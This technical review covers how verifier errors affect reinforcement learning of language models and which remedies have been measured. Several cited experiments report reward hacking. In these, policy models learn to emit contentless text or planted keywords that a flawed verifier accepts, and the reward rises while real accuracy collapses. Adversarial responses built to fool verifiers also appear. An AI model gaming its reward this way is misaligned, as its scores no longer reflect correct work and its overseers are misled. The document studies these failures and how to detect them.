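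Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks with artificial errors. Accuracy rose when Y was positive and fell when Y was negative. But Y alone doesn't determine the score. Gupta and Joshi report that, at a Y of 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. When training is limited, slower learning also lowers the final score.

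Gupta and Joshi cite a test of verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rules rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The index Y is therefore about 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the model, so replacing the rules with that model would nearly halve the signal on answers this easy to parse.

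### How much random noise can training tolerate?

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems, with unit tests as an almost error-free verifier whose verdicts they deliberately corrupted. In the main experiment, they reversed the test results for all responses to a question together, with a probability equal to the noise rate. The average validation score was 0.890 without noise. It stayed within one percentage point of that at noise rates up to 20%, fell by 2.0 points at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. The confidence intervals allow larger losses, up to 2.9 points at the 20% rate.

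Reversing a whole group is a mild kind of corruption. If two responses get +1 and two get −1, the reversal swaps the signs, so reversing a fraction p of the groups makes the average update (1 − 2p) times the clean one. At p = 0.20, 60% of the signal remains. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of individual responses, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they reversed 10% of whole groups. Errors on individual responses change how the responses to one question rank against each other, and GRPO learns from this ranking.

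How much reward error training can tolerate also depends on the policy model. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions were reversed, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although Y is 0.4 at that rate and the formula predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

These results are reassuring about verifiers whose mistakes have no pattern. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a question came up, and they note that this doesn't model persistent blind spots. A verifier that always rejects the written-out form of C_n^4 has such a blind spot.

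### Why patterned errors are worse

An error is systematic if it depends on something in the response or the question. Suppose that, among 1,000 responses, 300 are right and the verifier accepts 240 of them. Of the 700 wrong responses, it accepts 10 that share a feature that always makes it accept, and rejects the other 690. This verifier looks excellent on a static test, with a precision of 96% and an FPR of 1.4%. Its Y is 0.79, higher than in the previous example.

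But a response with the feature always gets a reward of 1, while a right response gets 0.8 on average. The average over all responses starts at 0.25, so both kinds have a positive advantage and become more common, and accuracy rises at first. Suppose that later half the responses are right and the other half have the feature. The average reward is now 0.9. Responses with the feature still have an advantage of +0.1, but right responses have an average advantage of −0.1 and start to become less common. If this continues, every response has the feature, the reward is 1, accuracy is zero, and the FPR has risen from 1.4% to 100% without any change to the verifier.

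The false negatives make this worse. If the verifier had accepted every correct response, correct answers and the exploit would have received the same reward, and training would not have pushed the policy model away from correct answers.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by deliberately adding errors to a verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, which a program can grade perfectly, and made the program misjudge certain responses. When it rejected correct answers in one common format, the false negatives only delayed learning, because the models stopped using that format and ended up close to the score they reached in training with accurate grading.

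Deliberately introduced false positives did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted answers close to the true value, the false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every response then earned the same reward, and improvement stopped. Two other runs rewarded any response that contained a chosen keyword. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with one keyword and 0.6% with the other, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier.

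The difference came from what the models wrote along with the keyword. One keyword fits into an ordinary worked solution, so the models kept doing the arithmetic. The other led them into a style of answer in which they made up the result. An error rate doesn't measure this effect. A keyword that the verifier rewarded only half the time didn't cause the same damage, because its average reward was too low to compete with that of right answers. In another comparison, one pattern of errors caused a collapse, while a second pattern with a higher error rate caused only a plateau.

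The planted triggers were easy to find, so these experiments show that the problem can happen but not how often it does with real verifiers. They suggest that, if a developer has to choose, a verifier that rejects some right answers is better than one that accepts a recognisable type of wrong answer.

### RM-7B on other datasets

RM-7B did well as a reward on the exam questions it was built for. Su and colleagues also used it to train Qwen2.5-7B on two collections with longer answers, WebInstruct (answers from web pages) and NaturalReasoning (answers written by language models). They used 30,000 questions from each for training and 5,000 for testing.

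| Algorithm | NaturalReasoning, exact match | NaturalReasoning, RM-7B | WebInstruct, exact match | WebInstruct, RM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 27.1% | 35.0% | 34.7% | 42.3% |
| RLOO | 29.4% | 39.8% | 33.9% | 44.0% |
| GRPO | 28.1% | 44.0% | 33.1% | 49.3% |

RM-7B leads by 7.6 to 16.2 percentage points. Su and colleagues describe the improvement as over 10%, which is true for RLOO and GRPO but not for REINFORCE. The verifier can evidently judge answers well enough to be useful, even in a style it wasn't trained on.

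This comparison favors RM-7B, though, because exact match is a very weak baseline here. Many of the references are whole sentences or paragraphs, which a policy model will almost never reproduce word for word. Su and colleagues report no runs on these datasets with the teacher or an untrained model as the verifier, so the results don't separate the effect of RM-7B's training from the effect of using any language model at all. They also report no human check of the grading on these longer answers.

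Some of the questions don't suit a verifier that checks only the last line of a response. One NaturalReasoning question requires a proof of an identity, and its reference answer is the identity itself. A response could match the reference by ending with the identity, whatever the quality of the proof.

On school mathematics, where references average 34 to 54 words, the policy model trained with RLOO scored 62.9% with RM-7B's soft rewards, 62.4% with the teacher's soft rewards, and 58.5% with exact match. RM-7B's lead over exact match was 5.0 points with REINFORCE++ and 5.1 with GRPO. However, RM-7B may have already seen school mathematics in training, if the preprint's account of its training data is correct.

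Exact match raised the score from 43.4% to 58.5%, which is surprising because it must reject nearly every answer to a question with a 40-word reference. The few references it could match may have been enough to teach the policy model to put a clear answer in its last line, which the grader checks.

### A policy model from another family

All of those runs used Qwen2.5-7B, the model whose responses RM-7B had learned to judge. An appendix gives results for two other policy models, trained with RLOO.

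| Source of reward | DeepSeek-Math-7B, mathematics | DeepSeek-Math-7B, exam questions | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 49.3% | 9.8% | 57.9% | 19.5% |
| Teacher, yes or no | 49.7% | 5.7% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Teacher, soft | 49.6% | 10.5% | 63.0% | 26.8% |
| RM-7B, yes or no | 23.1% | 8.5% | 63.4% | 22.7% |
| RM-7B, soft | 40.6% | 10.6% | 62.8% | 23.5% |

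When the policy model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a close relative of the original, training with RM-7B still gives better results than training with exact match. When the policy model is DeepSeek-Math-7B, RM-7B gives worse results than exact match in mathematics, by 8.7 points with soft rewards and 26.2 points with yes-or-no verdicts. The gap is largest on high-school questions, where accuracy is 16.8% with yes-or-no verdicts and 54.2% with exact match.

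Su and colleagues cite this table when they report "consistent trends" across Qwen and DeepSeek models. That is roughly true of soft rewards on exam questions, where RM-7B and the teacher both do slightly better than exact match, but not of mathematics, where the ranking is reversed. Their text doesn't discuss the reversal.

Any explanation is conjecture, because Su and colleagues don't publish the training rewards or examples of DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses. RM-7B learned from the last lines of Qwen responses, and DeepSeek-Math-7B may end its responses differently. If RM-7B rejected right answers because of this, DeepSeek-Math-7B had little to learn from. Alternatively, DeepSeek-Math-7B may have found wrong answers that RM-7B accepts and Qwen models rarely write. The run may also have been unstable, since each setting has only one result. Unreadable responses are an unlikely cause, because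 the teacher also judged DeepSeek-Math-7B's answers and did slightly better than exact match.

Having people label a few hundred of the DeepSeek model's responses from the start and end of training could separate the first two explanations. Low recall at the start would indicate an unfamiliar format, and a false positive rate that rose during training would indicate exploitation. The table doesn't include DeepSeek-Math-7B's score before training, so it isn't clear whether the model got worse or just failed to improve.

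A verifier can work as a reward for a policy model even if it was trained on another model's responses. General-verifier was trained on Gemini's responses, but it worked as a reward for Qwen2.5-7B in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

### A better test score and a worse training run

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, using Math-Verify to check answers and a language model as backup. To test whether the rewards were accurate, they had GPT-4o judge responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and compared its judgments with the training rewards.

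The table shows the static results alongside the outcome of training. The third column shows how often each verifier accepted responses that Huang and colleagues designed to fool it, as a range over six types of attack. None of these responses contained a correct answer.

| Model added to Math-Verify | Precision and recall on rejected responses | Deceptive responses accepted | Average score after training |
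|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, not fine-tuned to verify | 0.68 and 0.49 | 5–26% | 57.3 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 0.73 and 0.62 | 11–35% | 55.6 |
| General-verifier | 0.90 and 0.86 | 4–29% | 57.0 |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.90 and 0.78 | 0–1% | Not given |

R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B is the fine-tuned version of the second model in the table. It had better test scores, but training with it produced a worse policy model. After about 450 training steps, the verifier's reward suddenly rose while GPT-4o judged far fewer answers correct, and the policy model's benchmark scores collapsed. The policy model had learned to submit text with no mathematical content that the verifier accepted as correct. The 55.6 comes from the best checkpoint of the run, so it doesn't reflect the collapse.

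The fine-tuning data may explain why the verifier gets better at hard comparisons but worse at obvious ones, though this is a guess. The data came from a strong model's real attempts at mathematics problems. Such a model seldom writes nonsense, so the verifier had little chance to learn to reject it.

The same thing happened on two other datasets. The first two rows show results averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, and the last row shows results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

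| Training data | Before training | Math-Verify alone | With general-verifier | With R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

On Skywork-OR1, the reward diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts at about step 400. On WebInstruct-Verified, it diverged after about 200 steps, and the gap grew to about 0.2. The subjects outside mathematics may have made the verifier easier to exploit, but one run is too little evidence to conclude this, and the verifier was already exploitable in mathematics. The science test is also small, so General-verifier's lead of 3.6 points over Math-Verify amounts to seven questions.

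Neither kind of static test predicted which verifier would fail in training. General-verifier accepted up to 29% of the deceptive responses and the untuned verifier up to 26%, yet training on DeepScaleR didn't collapse with either one. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy model was too weak to find the untuned verifier's weaknesses. A stronger policy model might find them.

Whether training collapses can also depend on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers trained against the same judge ten times, changing only the random seed, and five of the runs collapsed. If a setup fails half the time, a single successful run is weak evidence that it is safe, and even three successes in a row would happen one time in eight.

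### Which remedies have measured results?

Huang and colleagues recommend verifiers that give a verdict directly over ones that reason first, which are less robust. They offer two explanations for the difference. The response can mislead a verifier while the verifier is writing out its reasoning, a step that verdict-only verifiers skip. Training on verdicts alone may also teach a model to ignore features of the text unrelated to correctness.

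They tested the recommendation in a training run with xVerify-3B-Ia. The difference between the reward and GPT-4o's verdicts never exceeded 0.004 and didn't grow. The policy model reached 21.7% on the 2024 AIME by step 550. The model trained with Math-Verify alone had scored 15.3%, and the one trained with R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B had scored 17.8%. This is the best direct evidence for any remedy here, although it comes from one run, and the AIME has only 30 problems.

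A direct verdict can't be enough by itself, because RM-7B also gives one and it failed with DeepSeek-Math-7B. xVerify also trained on responses from 19 models, and this variety could matter as much as the form of its output. Separating the two effects would require training one base model on the same examples with and without written reasoning, then using both versions as rewards.

Larger verifiers are harder to fool on average, but the rates vary between models of the same size and between studies. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted 1.2% of deceptive responses, while the mathematics version of the same size accepted 12.0%. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of responses that contained no answer, and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. The two studies used different attacks and probably different prompts. A low rate in one test therefore doesn't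 guarantee a low rate with another prompt, and this also applies to RM-7B's teacher.

A larger verifier did help with training in one experiment. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether the code would pass. The policy model's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 with real tests. Each verifier was used in only one run, and the two differed in more than size. Predicting whether code will pass is also a different task from comparing answers.

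Checking the reward against an independent judge takes little extra compute. Each training step in Huang and colleagues' setup produced 8,192 responses, so 1,000 extra verdicts at a checkpoint would add little. A developer who sees the reward and the judge's verdicts diverge can stop training and keep an earlier version of the policy model. On DeepScaleR this would have preserved a score of 55.6, barely above the 55.0 from rules alone. On Skywork-OR1 the best checkpoint was 3.2 points worse than with rules. Monitoring therefore limits the loss but doesn't improve the verifier. The independent judge must also have different weaknesses from the verifier, or it will miss the same exploits.

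Some methods correct the rewards mathematically. If the recall and FPR are known, the formula for J can be turned round to estimate correctness from a reward r:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r-\text{FPR}}{\text{recall}-\text{FPR}}$$

With a recall of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.057, the corrected reward is 1.27 for an accepted response and −0.08 for a rejected one. Right responses then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. But after the algorithm subtracts the group average, the correction only makes the signal about 1.35 times as large, much like a higher learning rate. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the correction completely. The correction would also amplify the reward for an exploit as much as the reward for a right answer.

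*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a correction in which a lightweight language model rechecks rejected responses. Corrections like this address only false negatives, so they do not remove exploitable false positives.

### When the policy model's skill transfers

A policy model trained on algebra may become better at writing Python. The policy model's skill has then transferred, but this doesn't show that the verifier could judge Python, because the benchmarks run after training test only the policy model, usually with their own graders.

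Su and colleagues describe results of this kind as strong generalisation to other benchmarks. They tested policy models trained on ExamQA with RLOO, without further training, on five mathematics benchmarks and three general ones.

| Source of reward during training | Mathematics average | General average |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.9% | 26.8% |
| Exact match | 49.6% | 31.7% |
| Teacher, soft | 49.2% | 34.3% |
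| RM-7B, soft | 50.6% | 34.0% |

Training with any of the rewards produced most of the improvement. In mathematics, the average rose by 11.7 points with RM-7B as the reward and by 10.7 with exact match, so the choice of verifier accounts for about one point. On the general benchmarks, the choice of verifier accounts for 2.3 of the 7.2 points. Only these smaller differences reflect the quality of RM-7B, and they reflect how well it judged responses to exam questions, because it never judged responses to benchmark questions during training.

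Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separated the effect of the training questions from the effect of the reward. In each run, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm on 5,000 questions from mathematics, a multi-subject web collection or ordinary chat. The reward came from rules, general-verifier or a preference-trained reward model that sees no reference answer. The table shows some of the results. HumanEval tests programming, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a language model prefers the trained model's reply to a chat request over a standard reply.

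| Training questions and reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, rules | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Web, general-verifier | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Web, preference reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% |
| Chat, preference reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

The rules in the second row can only compare mathematical answers. Training with them still raised the policy model's programming score by 24.4 points, although the mathematics questions included almost no programming. The policy model's skill therefore transferred to a subject that the verifier couldn't judge.

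The results were different for chat. With rules or general-verifier, AlpacaEval scores stayed at 35% or below, while the preference reward model reached 61.2% on chat questions. General-Reasoner-4B, which Ma and colleagues trained with general-verifier on 46 times as many questions, scored only 30.3%. A verifier that checks the final answer doesn't reward tone, clarity or completeness, so more data of the same kind doesn't help much. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave lower scores throughout, but the preference-trained model stayed well ahead.

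The similar mathematics scores also make a policy model's gains on benchmarks such as MATH-500 poor evidence that the verifier's verdicts were accurate. On the web questions, replacing general-verifier with a reward model that sees no reference changed every mathematics score by 1.5 points or less. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong preference reward model may partly capture correctness. The base model may also have had most of the ability already, so many different rewards could bring it out.

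Yin and colleagues' runs lasted 60 training iterations. Huang and colleagues saw rewards diverge from correctness after 200 to 450 steps, so runs this short could end before a weakness in the verifier shows up. A more direct test of whether a verifier transfers is to train a policy model with it on the new subject for several hundred steps and compare the verifier's verdicts with independent ones throughout. Huang and colleagues did this on WebInstruct-Verified with a verifier trained only on mathematics, and the policy model answered one fewer GPQA-Diamond question correctly after training than before.
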